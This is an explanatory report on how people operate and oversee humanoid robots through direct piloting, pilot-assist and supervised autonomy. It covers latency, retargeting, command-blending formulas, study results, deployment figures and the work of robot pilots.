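# Human oversight of humanoid robots: direct piloting, pilot-assist and supervised autonomy

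## The three ways of operating a humanoid robot

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms, a head and usually two legs. Engineers choose this shape so the robot can work among shelves, doors and tools made for people. Makers of general-purpose humanoids want one machine to do many jobs, whereas an ordinary factory arm repeats one. People operate humanoids in three ways. In direct piloting, a person (the pilot) commands the robot's movements continuously and in real time; engineers call this teleoperation when the pilot works from a distance. In pilot-assist, which researchers call shared control or shared autonomy, the pilot still drives, but software corrects, completes or limits the commands. In supervised autonomy, the robot's software selects and carries out the movements while a person (the supervisor) monitors it and can step in.

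Suppose a humanoid robot has to clear a table after dinner by carrying two plates, a bowl and a half-full wine glass to the kitchen counter.

Under direct piloting, the pilot sees the table through the robot's cameras, often in a headset, and moves the robot's hands by moving their own. The pilot decides to take the glass first, then chooses the hand's angle of approach, when to close the fingers and how fast to lift. If the glass starts to tip, the pilot has to notice and react, because no software is tracking the glass.

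Pilot-assist splits the same movement between the pilot and software. The pilot chooses the glass and steers the hand towards it. Over the last few centimetres, the software lines the fingers up with the stem and closes them gently. It then keeps the glass upright while the pilot steers it to the counter. Control authority is the share of the robot's final command that a person or program determines. Here, the pilot has nearly all of it while the hand crosses the table, but it can shift within a second, so that the software has nearly all of it as the fingers close.

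Under supervised autonomy, someone asks the robot to clear a table, and software decides the order of the objects, the route and every grasp. The supervisor watches, perhaps from another building, and keeps deciding whether to let the robot continue. If the robot's hand approaches the glass from a bad angle, the supervisor can pause the robot, tell it to leave the glass, or take over the arm and move the glass. Each of these is an intervention, meaning any action by a person that corrects, stops or replaces what the robot is doing on its own. Taking over the arm and giving it back are also handovers, meaning transfers of control between robot and person.

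### Where the division comes from

The division into three follows *Honesty in Technology Communications, Marketing, and Storytelling*, a 2023 blog post by Sanctuary AI, a robot maker in Vancouver. Viewers of the company's videos kept asking whether a person was driving the robot. Sanctuary answered that a person was in most of the videos, and it listed three modes for its machines: piloted, working independently under the company's AI control system, or a hybrid of both (pilot-assist). The post also described a pilot taking over a task that the robot could not do alone, finishing it, and training the system in the process, so a single task can involve more than one mode.

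A robot that worked independently could still have a human supervisor. When Sanctuary AI launched its Phoenix robot in May 2023, it listed human supervision, teleoperation and fleet management among the functions of the control system. The Logic reported that a person would always supervise Phoenix, with many people overseeing a few robots at first and a few people commanding many robots later. Engineers call the number of robots per supervisor "fan-out".

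A robot's results are hard to interpret without knowing which mode it was operated in. In 2023 Sanctuary AI announced that its robot had correctly completed 110 retail tasks, such as packing, tagging and folding, during a week in a clothing shop in British Columbia. The company did not state which mode it used. If a pilot controlled the robot throughout, the trial tested its hands but very little of its software.

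The idea of overseeing a machine instead of steering it is much older than humanoids. Engineers call it supervisory control, and its classic statement is a 1978 report on undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sound signals travel slowly through water, so a pilot at the surface who steered an arm on the seabed had to make a move, then wait to see the result. Sheridan and Verplank wanted the person to set goals and a computer near the arm to control its movements, and they laid out ten levels for dividing a decision between the two. At level 1 the person makes every choice and the computer at most carries it out. At level 5 the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. At level 6 it performs the action unless the person stops it in time. At level 10 it does the whole job and determines whether to tell the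 person anything. The step from 5 to 6 is a large one for a supervisor, because at level 6 the robot acts even if the supervisor has looked away. Later scales of robot autonomy refine the same idea.

### The layers of control

Clearing the table requires decisions at four levels: choosing the task (the glass, then the plates), planning the movement (a path for the hand that misses the bowl), moving the joints along that path, and keeping the robot from falling over as it moves.

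The lower control layers work far faster than a person can. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoids, gives the rates for two systems. GR00T N1, a control model from the chip company Nvidia, interprets images and instructions 10 times a second and issues actions 120 times a second. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, combines slower reasoning with a program that updates the movement 200 times a second and joint control that runs about a thousand times a second.

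Balance is the strictest of the four. As a humanoid walks, the point on the floor where the ground's push balances the robot's weight and motion (the zero-moment point) has to stay inside the area marked out by its feet, which changes with every step. A late correction can make the robot fall. A wheeled robot that loses its connection can often stand still, but a two-legged one has to keep balancing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that planning and learning can run on a nearby server despite the delay, while balance has to run on the robot itself.

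No pilot could control every joint of a humanoid robot directly. Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and the moment a person's response takes effect there. It includes the time for the image to reach the person, for the person to react and for the command to travel back. If this takes half a second, a joint controller running a thousand times a second makes 500 corrections in the meantime. A robot walking at 1.4 metres a second, the speed listed in *NEO*, 1X's product page for a home humanoid, covers 70 centimetres. The separate joint movements listed there add up to 75, 44 of them in the hands, which is more than anyone could command one by one.

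Even a "directly piloted" humanoid usually balances itself. When the pilot moves a hand forward, a program called the whole-body controller works out how the robot's shoulder, elbow and wrist must move, then shifts the hips and torso to offset the weight of the outstretched arm. The three modes differ in how many of the upper control layers the person handles.

| Layer | Direct piloting | Pilot-assist | Supervised autonomy |
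|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Pilot | Usually the pilot | A person sets the job; software orders the steps |
| Planning the movement | Pilot | Pilot and software together | Software |
| Moving the joints | Software, following the pilot's motions | Software | Software |
| Keeping balance | Software | Software | Software |

This matters when something goes wrong. A pilot who drops the glass may well have made a mistake, but if the robot topples while the pilot is reaching normally, the fault is more likely in a layer the pilot doesn't control. Some robots don't have this problem. New Atlas reported that the robot in Sanctuary's shop trial had only an upper body, so it didn't have to balance on legs.

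### How work moves from the pilot to the software

In supervised autonomy, a learned policy often does the work of the upper layers. The policy is a trained model that turns camera images, sensor readings and instructions into robot actions. Much of its training data comes from pilots. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* explains that a pilot performs a task through the robot many times while the system records camera and touch data. The touch data helps the model treat a wine glass differently from a plastic cup that looks the same. Simulation and trial-and-error learning supply other parts of the training. Engineers don't write a rule for handling the wine glass, so a supervisor has no rule to look up when the robot does something odd with it.

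Sanctuary planned to automate work in stages. *From High-Dexterity Tactile Telerobots to General-Purpose Robots with Human-Like Intelligence* (Fishel, 2023), a conference talk by one of its researchers, presents the stages as a list of questions, starting with whether people can do the job and describe it unambiguously, and then whether the robot can do it with a pilot. Only after that would Sanctuary try to automate the sub-tasks, then the whole task, the planning and finally the setting of goals. Fishel's reason for going slowly was that robotics cannot collect as much training data as chatbots had.

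Speed is one reason to make the move. Fishel reported tests, first published in 2020, of a robot arm and hand that a pilot controlled with touch-feedback gloves. Setting a table took 10.75 seconds with a bare hand and 129.87 seconds through the robot, about twelve times as long. The gap was narrower for moving small blocks, at 87.3 a minute by hand and 19.0 through the robot. The tests show that a skilled person can be very slow when working through a robot's hand, but the ratios do not carry over to today's machines, because the equipment is now old and was a single arm, not a humanoid.

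### The people involved

The pilot and the supervisor have their hands on or near the controls. The owner or site operator decides where the robot works, what jobs it gets and who may walk past it. The manufacturer builds the robot, writes and updates its software, and often keeps a connection to it after delivery. Anyone else within the robot's reach is a bystander, such as a warehouse worker in the same aisle, a dinner guest or a child.

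One company or person can fill several of these roles. Agility Robotics, the American maker of a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, has a rental plan under which it keeps ownership and charges about $8,500 a month, according to its stock-market filing (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The warehouse firm then runs the site without owning the robot. The roles overlap more in a home. 1X offers NEO's owner a phone app and a virtual-reality headset for piloting the robot, and through a service called Expert Mode, the company's own staff can guide it through unfamiliar chores at booked times.

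Bystanders have the least influence over the robot and usually have no controls. In workplaces, their protection currently depends largely on where the robots operate. Agility's co-founder Damion Shelton told a US Senate subcommittee that safety often lags behind technical ability, and that the company had therefore started in controlled environments (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). According to GeekWire, Agility intends the next version of Digit to work beside people without barriers.

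### Deployment in late 2026

Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 since January, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites a second firm's estimate of 16,500 for the quarter and adds that almost all of them come from China. Far fewer seem to be doing a job. The founder of LinkerBot, a robotics company, estimated that about 20,000 were installed in 2025 but only a few thousand were actually working, with most of the rest bought for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment analysis.

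Agility has published the fullest record of paid work. Its filing reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, roughly what nine of its Digit robots would log in a year if each worked its maximum of 20 hours a day. Robots may not yet be working at all nine sites, because in June the company spoke of "deployment commitments" at nine facilities, as reported in Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* (2026). The numbers per site are small. Agility lists three robots at the Georgia warehouse of GXO, a logistics company, where Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic crates) since 2024. The parts maker Schaeffler counts three Digits in its American plants, while Agility's own slides list eight.

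Those hours appear to have been supervised autonomy, since Shelton's testimony describes engineers developing applications for Digit to run. But Nexithon Technologies found that no maker publishes the share of tasks that need a person, so outsiders can't tell a robot that works alone from one that needs help every ten minutes. Agility does claim about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If that means totes handled correctly, and the rate held for all 100,000, about 2,000 were mishandled and a person or machine had to correct them.

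More workplace robots are on order than in use. GXO and the Texan robot maker Apptronik plan to test the Apollo humanoid in working warehouses from 2027 and, if the trials meet their targets, to deploy up to 1,000 robots over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Manufacturers' videos often don't make clear which mode a robot is in. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them in October. Three, all from Figure, included a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had partial labels, and five had no labels. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. None of the videos indicated when a person was steering.

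Humanoid robots are at an even earlier stage in homes. Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were new to them, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the robots finished 56% of the trials, against 9% for a model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour. A person would still have to finish more than four jobs in ten. 1X describes NEO as autonomous by default, though it promises early owners only "basic autonomy". Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that human operators would steer it at first.

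## Piloting the robot directly

When a 1X employee steers a NEO to a customer's dishwasher, sensors measure the employee's movements and software converts them into targets for the robot's body, which is a different size. The whole-body controller then moves the robot's joints towards those targets. Cameras, and sometimes microphones and touch sensors, send feedback to the pilot, who adjusts their movements. Every step adds delay or loses information, and any step can introduce a mistake.

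### Capturing the pilot's movement

Many pilots wear an ordinary virtual-reality headset. *HuMiT* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) paired one with two hand controllers and two trackers on the pilot's lower legs. The headset's software estimates the position of 24 points on the body about 80 times a second. It infers the positions of the hips, elbows and shoulders because the pilot wears no sensors there. The kit takes less than a minute to put on and works wherever the Wi-Fi reaches.

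Motion-capture suits are more accurate, but they carry markers that cameras around the room track, so they are expensive, need a lot of calibration and keep the pilot in that room. An exoskeleton is a jointed frame that the pilot wears on the arms or hands. It tracks the pilot's joints directly, and some models push back when the robot touches something. But it is cumbersome, and the pilot usually has to steer the robot's legs with a joystick or pedals.

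If the equipment tracks the whole body, the pilot has to walk as far as the robot walks and squat when it squats, which is tiring and takes space. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the pilot operates from a chair instead. Pushing both foot pedals forward makes the robot walk, pushing one makes it turn, and extra flaps make it squat or stand. The headset's cameras track the pilot's bare hands, so the robot can carry a tool while it walks.

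Pilots work faster when they can move several of the robot's body parts at once. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of piloted robot work and also reports the team's own tests. In one test, pilots picked an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. The median time was 35.7 seconds when they had to steer each body part in turn with the hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when the headset steered the robot's base and head and software positioned the waist.

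### Fitting the movement to another body

The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid that appears in many of these studies, is about 1.3 metres tall, so its limbs are much shorter than an adult pilot's. Engineers use the term "retargeting" for converting the pilot's movements to fit the robot's body.

It starts with a calibration. The pilot holds a set pose, such as both arms straight out to the sides, while software compares their limb lengths with the robot's. The ratio for each limb is its scale factor, and after that the calculation is short:

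robot's hand position = scale factor × pilot's hand position

*ExtremControl* (Xiong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measures the pilot's and the robot's hand positions from their shoulders. If the pilot's arm is 70 centimetres long and the robot's is 42, the scale factor is 0.6, so when the pilot's hand is 50 centimetres from the shoulder, the robot's hand goes to 30 centimetres from the robot's shoulder. The robot's arm is then half-stretched whenever the pilot's is, but the pilot can no longer judge distances by feel and has to watch the robot's hand.

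Some systems also calculate an angle for every joint, adjusting the angles repeatedly until the robot's pose matches the pilot's. This takes time and can become unstable in certain arm positions, which makes the robot jitter. Xiong and colleagues avoid this calculation by sending the controller only the positions and angles of the hands, feet, torso and pelvis. Their conversion takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

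Under absolute mapping, a given pilot pose always produces the same robot pose, so a pilot who scratches their nose moves the robot's arm too. Under relative mapping, the robot copies only changes in position. The pilot can disconnect, move their arm somewhere more comfortable and reconnect, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. The Maniformer team recommends absolute mapping for large, continuous movements but prefers relative mapping for small work areas and for pilots who often shift position, although each disconnection adds a pause.

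### What the pilot does not control

HuMiT's whole-body controller receives the height and velocity of the pelvis and the positions and angles of the wrists and ankles. It combines these with readings from the robot's sensors and sets target angles for 29 joints. Cao and colleagues trained the controller in simulation on recordings of human movement. They added random pushes and varied the floor's friction and the weight of the limbs so that it would work on a real robot.

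The pilot therefore has no direct command over the elbows, the knees or the way the robot shifts its weight. The G1's arm has seven joints, so the elbow can be in several positions for the same hand position. It could hit a shelf even when the hand is where the pilot wants it. Xiong and colleagues list unnatural arm poses among their system's faults.

The controller's training also limits what a pilot can make the robot do. HuMiT's training recordings mostly showed people upright, so it handles kneeling and crawling badly. Cao and colleagues did not train it to carry heavy objects while walking.

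The control settings also affect how hard the robot pushes. An opening door swings in an arc, and a pilot who can't feel the door won't follow that arc exactly. A stiff controller drags the robot's hand along the pilot's path, while a yielding one lets the door guide the hand. The Maniformer team had an experienced pilot open a door 30 times with each. Stiff control succeeded in 83.3% of trials, and the force in a typical run peaked at 120.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 12-kilogram load. Yielding control succeeded every time, and the force peaked at 34.6 newtons. Both were direct piloting rather than pilot-assist, because the pilot chose every movement.

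### What the pilot sees, hears and feels

The pilot usually sees through a pair of cameras, one for each eye, on a motorised neck that turns with the pilot's head. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation*, Graves, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave their pilots a view 90 degrees wide and 60 degrees high. That is less than half the width a person normally sees, so a child walking up from the side could easily be out of view. Sound can help the pilot notice what the cameras miss, if the connection carries it. NEO has four microphones and three speakers, according to DroneXL, a technology news site.

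Most pilots cannot feel what the robot touches. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* compared the work to pouring red wine with numb hands, and gave the lack of touch as one reason a piloted NEO moves so slowly. Engineers have been trying for years to give pilots a sense of touch. In the 2022 final of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a competition for remotely piloted robots, one task was to pick out a rough stone by feel. The winning robot, from the University of Bonn, moved on wheels.

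Graves and colleagues tested two cheap substitutes for touch on 32 people, 27 of them new to piloting robots. The pilots worked in pairs, using two G1s to lift a plastic crate and turn it over. When a robot's finger touched the crate, its pilot got a vibration on the same finger, a musical note, both or neither. All 32 ranked vibration with video above notes with video. Neither cue made a detectable difference to completion times or failures, but with only 16 pairs, the study could not reliably detect an effect on time smaller than about 45%. The robots had touch sensors only on the fingers and palms, so the cues missed contact with other parts, such as the wrist and forearm, which were involved in 29% of the contact time. Only 19% of the pilots felt they could tell how much force they were using.

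Equipment that presses on the pilot's hand seems to help more with force. In *Compact and Wide-Force-Range Magnetorheological Hand Exoskeleton for Kinesthetic Feedback in Teleoperation* (2026), twelve people gripped an object through a robot hand. The robot's finger pressed with an average of 4.6 newtons when they had only video, and 3.5 newtons, or 24% less, when an exoskeleton also resisted their grip. The 19 participants in *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction* (2026) also pressed more gently in all three tasks when they had fingertip feedback, which would help a pilot hold something fragile, such as a wine glass.

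### How far the hand travels before a correction

Suppose the robot's hand is moving towards the wine glass at 0.5 metres a second when someone moves the glass. The equipment adds 200 milliseconds in total, for the picture to reach the pilot and for the command to take effect. The pilot needs another 250 milliseconds to react. The hand travels:

0.5 m/s × (0.20 s + 0.25 s) = 0.225 m

The hand moves about 22 centimetres before the correction takes effect, which is more than the height of the glass. Halving the equipment's delay would only cut the distance to 17.5 centimetres, because the pilot's reaction time stays the same. Halving the hand's speed would cut it to about 11 centimetres, and a pilot can slow down at once, without new equipment.

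Engineers usually publish only the delay between the pilot's movement and the robot's, which leaves out the time for the video to reach the pilot and for the pilot to react. Graves and colleagues estimated a delay of 87 milliseconds for the movement and 57 for the video. Adding 250 milliseconds of reaction time brings the total to 394 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 0.5 metres a second travels almost 20 centimetres. Buyers of a piloting system therefore need to know which of these delays a quoted figure includes.

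The fastest recent systems have cut the delay between the pilot's movement and the robot's to well under a tenth of a second. Xiong and colleagues measured 54 milliseconds with motion capture and 64 with a headset, and Cao and colleagues measured a median of 65. *Teleopit* (2026) reports a delay of about 50 to 150 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, depending on which part of the system is responding. *MIRROR* (2026), which tracks the pilot with a camera, is slower, with a delay of about 170 milliseconds, or 250 with a whole-body controller running.

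These delay figures depend heavily on the set-up. Xiong and colleagues used published videos to estimate the delays of ten other humanoid systems, which ranged from 178 to more than 700 milliseconds, including 234 for TWIST2 and 427 for SONIC. Cao and colleagues ran versions of both with their own headset and measured 120 milliseconds for TWIST2 and 245 for SONIC. A site operator can check its own system's delay by filming the pilot and the robot in one shot with a high-speed camera and counting the frames between their movements.

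Delay often comes from methods used to smooth the robot's motion. SONIC waits for 200 milliseconds of the pilot's movement so that its controller can look ahead, which makes the robot's motion smoother but later. Filters that steady a shaky hand can also add delay. Maniformer reports that some filters took less than a hundredth of a millisecond to compute, yet made the robot's movement lag by more than 200 milliseconds at certain speeds of motion. The robot's slowest body part matters too, because a fast arm still has to wait for a slow gripper to close.

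Distance seems to matter less than people might expect. Light takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres through optical fibre, although real routes are longer and network equipment adds further delay. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people piloting a robot over that distance noticed no significant difference from piloting one nearby, but the task was simple and a harder one might have shown a difference.

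### What delay does to the work

Xiong and colleagues added delay and ran ten trials of each task on a G1. The piloted robot returned 80% of ping-pong balls at a delay of about 50 milliseconds and 20% at 200 milliseconds. The delay affected cube stacking less, raising the average time from 7.6 to 10.1 seconds. A pilot can wait for the picture to catch up before letting go of a cube, but has no time to wait when returning a ball.

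Delay affects precise work more than rough work. In a simulation, the Maniformer team asked pilots to move a robot's hand to a target two centimetres across. It took them about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800. They overshot, waited to see where the hand had ended up, and then moved back. When the total delay was below about 100 milliseconds, pilots hardly noticed it, and reducing it further helped little. Driving seems to tolerate more delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), which tested mobile robots rather than humanoids, speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

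### Timed results on real tasks

The October 2026 study by Ali Pour and colleagues is useful because it took place on an active construction site and timed the same people with and without the robot. Two pilots, one used to virtual reality and one new to it, each used a G1 to do two tasks ten times. In the first, the robot had to pick up a misplaced hand tool, walk about four metres and put it in a bin. In the second, it had to grasp a paint roller and cover at least 90% of a sheet of paper.

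| Task | Trials | Success rate | Average time through the robot | Average time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool transport | 20 | 100% | 72 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Surface painting | 20 | 80% | 149 seconds | 47 seconds |

Moving a tool through the robot took about 18 times as long as moving it by hand, mostly because of the walking and repositioning. Painting took only about three times as long, because the robot mostly stood still. The pilot with headset experience was faster at both tasks, taking 62 seconds to move the tool, while the newcomer took 83.

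The success rates are uncertain, since twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. The study had only two pilots, which is little evidence of how others would do, and painting a sheet of paper is much easier than painting a wall. Still, the study shows that a seated person can get a humanoid to do simple site work with equipment already on sale, though not that doing so would save anyone money.

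HuMiT's trials were on a wider range of whole-body movements. One pilot made ten attempts at each task, again with a G1.

| Task | Successes out of 10 | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a thrown ball | 2 | The robot's arms reach differently from the pilot's |
| Carrying a water jug | 9 | The jug tipped out of the robot's grasp |
| Pushing a wheeled chair | 5 | The chair was hard to steer |
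| Sitting down on a chair | 7 | The chair was out of view once the robot had turned |
| Hanging up a coat | 6 | The pilot could not control the hanger's angle |

Two systems with longer delays never caught the ball. They stayed stable in the other four tasks, but the pilot had to stop and correct after each movement. Low delay therefore made catching the ball possible and the other tasks quicker, but it did not fix the robot's limited reach or view.

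Smaller and simpler machines can perform much worse. In *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pilot working with a 220-millisecond delay moved only two of six blocks to the right place in ten minutes. But humanoids can do delicate work when experts pilot them. At UC San Diego, surgeons at a console have used humanoids to remove gallbladders from pigs.

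The best-known home trial is from October 2025, when Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried a NEO. A 1X pilot wearing a headset controlled the robot, and Fortune (2025) confirmed that it did none of the tasks autonomously. According to DroneXL, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and five minutes to load three glasses and some dishes into the dishwasher. Folding one garment took two minutes. Stern reported that NEO "nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper*, 2025).

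This was one journalist's visit with an early robot, and the coverage gives no count of attempts or failures. But the visit suggests that a trained pilot does not make a humanoid quick or steady. The pilot also saw into the kitchen through the robot's cameras, which is a privacy problem for any home that allows remote access.

### How errors arise and how pilots correct them

In direct piloting, the pilot is usually the only one checking the work. When they notice a mistake, they stop, move the robot's hand back and try again. If they can't see or feel the error, nobody corrects it. In the construction study, the painting failures came mostly from a missed or unstable grip on the roller. A worker would feel the handle slipping and tighten their fingers, but the pilot had to see it slip before they could respond.

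A narrow view causes a different kind of mistake. For example, HuMiT's pilot lost sight of the chair when the robot turned round to sit on it. The pilot could only look before turning and remember where the chair was, or turn the robot back. A second person near the robot could warn the pilot, but that adds to the cost of an already slow job.

Mismatched posture is harder to spot because the pilot's own body feels normal. A pilot may stretch out to catch a ball, for example, while the robot's arm follows a different path or can't reach that far. Recalibrating for each new pilot helps with differences in body size but can't make up for joints the robot lacks. Graves and colleagues had their pilots lean against a table because the robots' waists were fixed and couldn't copy a pilot bending forward.

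Headsets also make many people ill. In the same study, 18 of the 32 pilots rated their discomfort at 7 or more out of 10, and two had to sit down. The 18 reported a heavier workload than the others, although their pairs were not measurably slower. The Maniformer team found that pilots could work for an average of about 19 minutes in a headset and 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before they felt discomfort. The headset figure leaves out two sessions that ended after 3 and 8 minutes, so the true average is lower. For a long shift at a fixed station, a screen is the better choice, and headset pilots need frequent breaks. The robot may also need breaks, since the G1's motors overheated in long construction sessions.

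Pilots get much faster with practice. Graves and colleagues found that the time for the harder crate task fell by 19% with each new round and roughly halved over one session. All eight failures in 128 attempts were in that task, and five of them came in the first round. Six of the Maniformer team's pilots started at about 180 to 400 successful items per hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. A trial with new pilots therefore underestimates what the equipment can do, and work will stay slow at a site that keeps losing pilots.

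The robot can stop getting good commands when the headset loses track of a hand, the pilot takes the headset off, or the network fails. The robots in the crate study held their pose when tracking failed and paused when the headset came off. This was safe because they were kneeling with their shins strapped to a platform, but a walking humanoid can't safely freeze in mid-step.

### Piloting to collect training data

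Much piloting also collects demonstrations for training learned policies, and sometimes that is its only purpose. Ali Pour and colleagues recorded every construction session, so even a slow job produced useful data. Piloting also tests the hardware. Sanctuary AI points out that it makes little sense to train software to pick up a glass if the robot's hands can't hold one.

A policy trained on such recordings also learns the pilot's bad habits. The Maniformer team trained four policies on a block-moving task, each with 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. The policies smoothed out some of the jerkiness but kept about 90% of the extra distance. The robot took 32.6 seconds when 80% of the demonstrations were flawed, compared with 25.3 seconds when all were clean. Delay and awkward controls cause many of these detours, so a poor piloting system can still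 slow the robot down when it later works without a pilot.

The pilot also has to avoid using information the robot doesn't have. In another test, the robot had to pick up a block with its nearer hand, but the block started outside the view of the robot's cameras. Some pilots stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it straight away. The policy trained on their recordings chose the correct hand half the time, no better than chance. In other demonstrations, the pilot saw through the robot's cameras and leaned the robot over to find the block before choosing a hand. The policy trained on those chose correctly in all 30 trials, though it completed the whole task in only 60% of them.

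Good piloting means something different when the recordings will be used to train a robot. On a paid job, a pilot who fumbles a wine glass but recovers and gets it to the counter has succeeded. In data collection, that recording may have to be thrown out, and a slow look around the table may be worth keeping. The Maniformer team wants collectors to judge a demonstration by its path, smoothness and duration as well as its success. A manager who pays pilots per completed task and also uses the recordings for training is likely to get poor data, because the pilots will work for speed.

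The job is repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. According to Workers' Daily's *我是机器人的“班主任”* ("I am the robots' class teacher", 2026), Tan Ning, a pilot in Qingdao, China, teaches robots actions such as grasping a water bottle. Tan repeats one such action 1,000 times and records several thousand attempts a day, until the hand on the controller goes numb. After each miss, Tan resets the scene and starts again. The recordings also need cleaning and labelling afterwards.

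Pay can be low. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026) ("On 120 yuan a day, I teach robots") reports that some Chinese data collectors earn about 17 dollars a day, and some quit after a month. The article also describes workers collecting data without a robot, either by doing chores with a hand-held gripper that records its own movement or by wearing a camera that films what they see. If those methods work well enough, companies will need fewer pilots to collect training data, but they will still need people who can take control of a robot on a job.

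China has started to treat piloting humanoid robots as a skilled trade. In August 2026, an examination centre under the industry ministry and the robot maker Leju released a three-level certificate for humanoid robot technicians. The lowest level covers basic set-up, remote control, and collecting and labelling data, and the middle level adds fault diagnosis and more complex operation.

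## Piloting with automatic assistance

In pilot-assist, software does part of the close work that is hard for a pilot who sees through a camera and has no sense of touch. The software can help in four ways, and one robot may use several of them.

| Kind of help | What the software does as the robot's hand reaches for the wine glass | What the pilot controls |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Changes a command only if it would bring the hand too close to something, such as the bowl | Every movement within the limit |
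| Blending | Averages the pilot's command with its own during the whole reach | A share of every movement |
| Completing | Estimates that the pilot wants the glass, then lines the fingers up with the stem | The choice of object and most of the reach |
| Taking over a sub-task | Grasps and lifts the glass on its own | The rest of the task, and often the other arm |

### Blending the two commands

Blending takes one line of arithmetic:

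u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_software

Here u is the command that the robot receives, and λ (lambda) is the software's control authority, from 0 (the pilot alone) to 1 (the software alone). Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa set out the approach in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) still lists this approach among the most widely used methods.

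Suppose the pilot drives towards an obstacle at 0.40 metres a second, the software commands a stop, and λ is 0.3:

(0.7 × 0.40 m/s) + (0.3 × 0 m/s) = 0.28 m/s

The robot slows down but still hits the obstacle. To stop it at the same λ, the software would have to command 0.93 metres a second in reverse. If the software can command zero speed but not reverse, the robot stops only at λ = 1, when the pilot is no longer driving, so a blend can't guarantee a stop.

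*Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) used a λ of 0.3 on a four-legged robot and lowered it to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. This gives operators more authority when they intervene, but an operator commanding 0.40 metres a second towards an obstacle would still get 0.36.

Ten people steered the robot, a Unitree Go2 that stands 28 centimetres tall, around ten posts. Each made two runs without help, two with it, and a fifth past ropes that the robot's laser scanner could not detect. With help, they used the joystick for 42% of the time instead of 88%, and a measure of effort based on the size of their commands fell by 51%. The runs took about the same time, 26.4 seconds with help and 24.6 without.

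The robot didn't hit anything in any of the 50 runs, and its closest approach to a post was nearly the same with and without assistance. The study therefore shows that assistance reduced the operators' work, but it shows no gain in safety. Unlike most remote pilots, the operators could see the robot directly from beside the course.

A fixed λ works badly when the pilot and the software disagree about direction. At λ = 0.5, equal and opposite commands cancel out and the robot stands still. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, compared three ways of setting λ on a single robot arm, with a learned policy supplying the software's commands. Fourteen people used a gamepad to do two tasks in simulation, and 13 of them did two more with a real arm that they watched through a webcam. The first method gave each side half the authority. The second gave the pilot all of it whenever they moved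 the stick. The third calculated λ from the angle θ between the two commands:

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

When the pilot's and the software's commands point the same way, the software has 99.8% of the authority. When the commands are at right angles, each has half, and when they point in opposite directions, the pilot has 99.8%.

| Who was in control | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
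|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Pilot alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| λ set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Pilot overrides the software | 65.5% | 77.4% |

In simulation, the equal blend was no better than the pilot alone, probably because one task required the pilot to keep moving against the policy. On the real arm's tasks, stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup, all three methods beat the pilot alone, and the simple override did best. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) reports similar outcomes for continuous sharing and plain switching between manual and automatic driving on a telepresence robot. These results give a site operator good reason to try a simple override before paying for something more elaborate. The size of the gain may not hold for other equipment. A gamepad is a clumsy way to move an arm, so a pilot using a headset would have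 less to gain.

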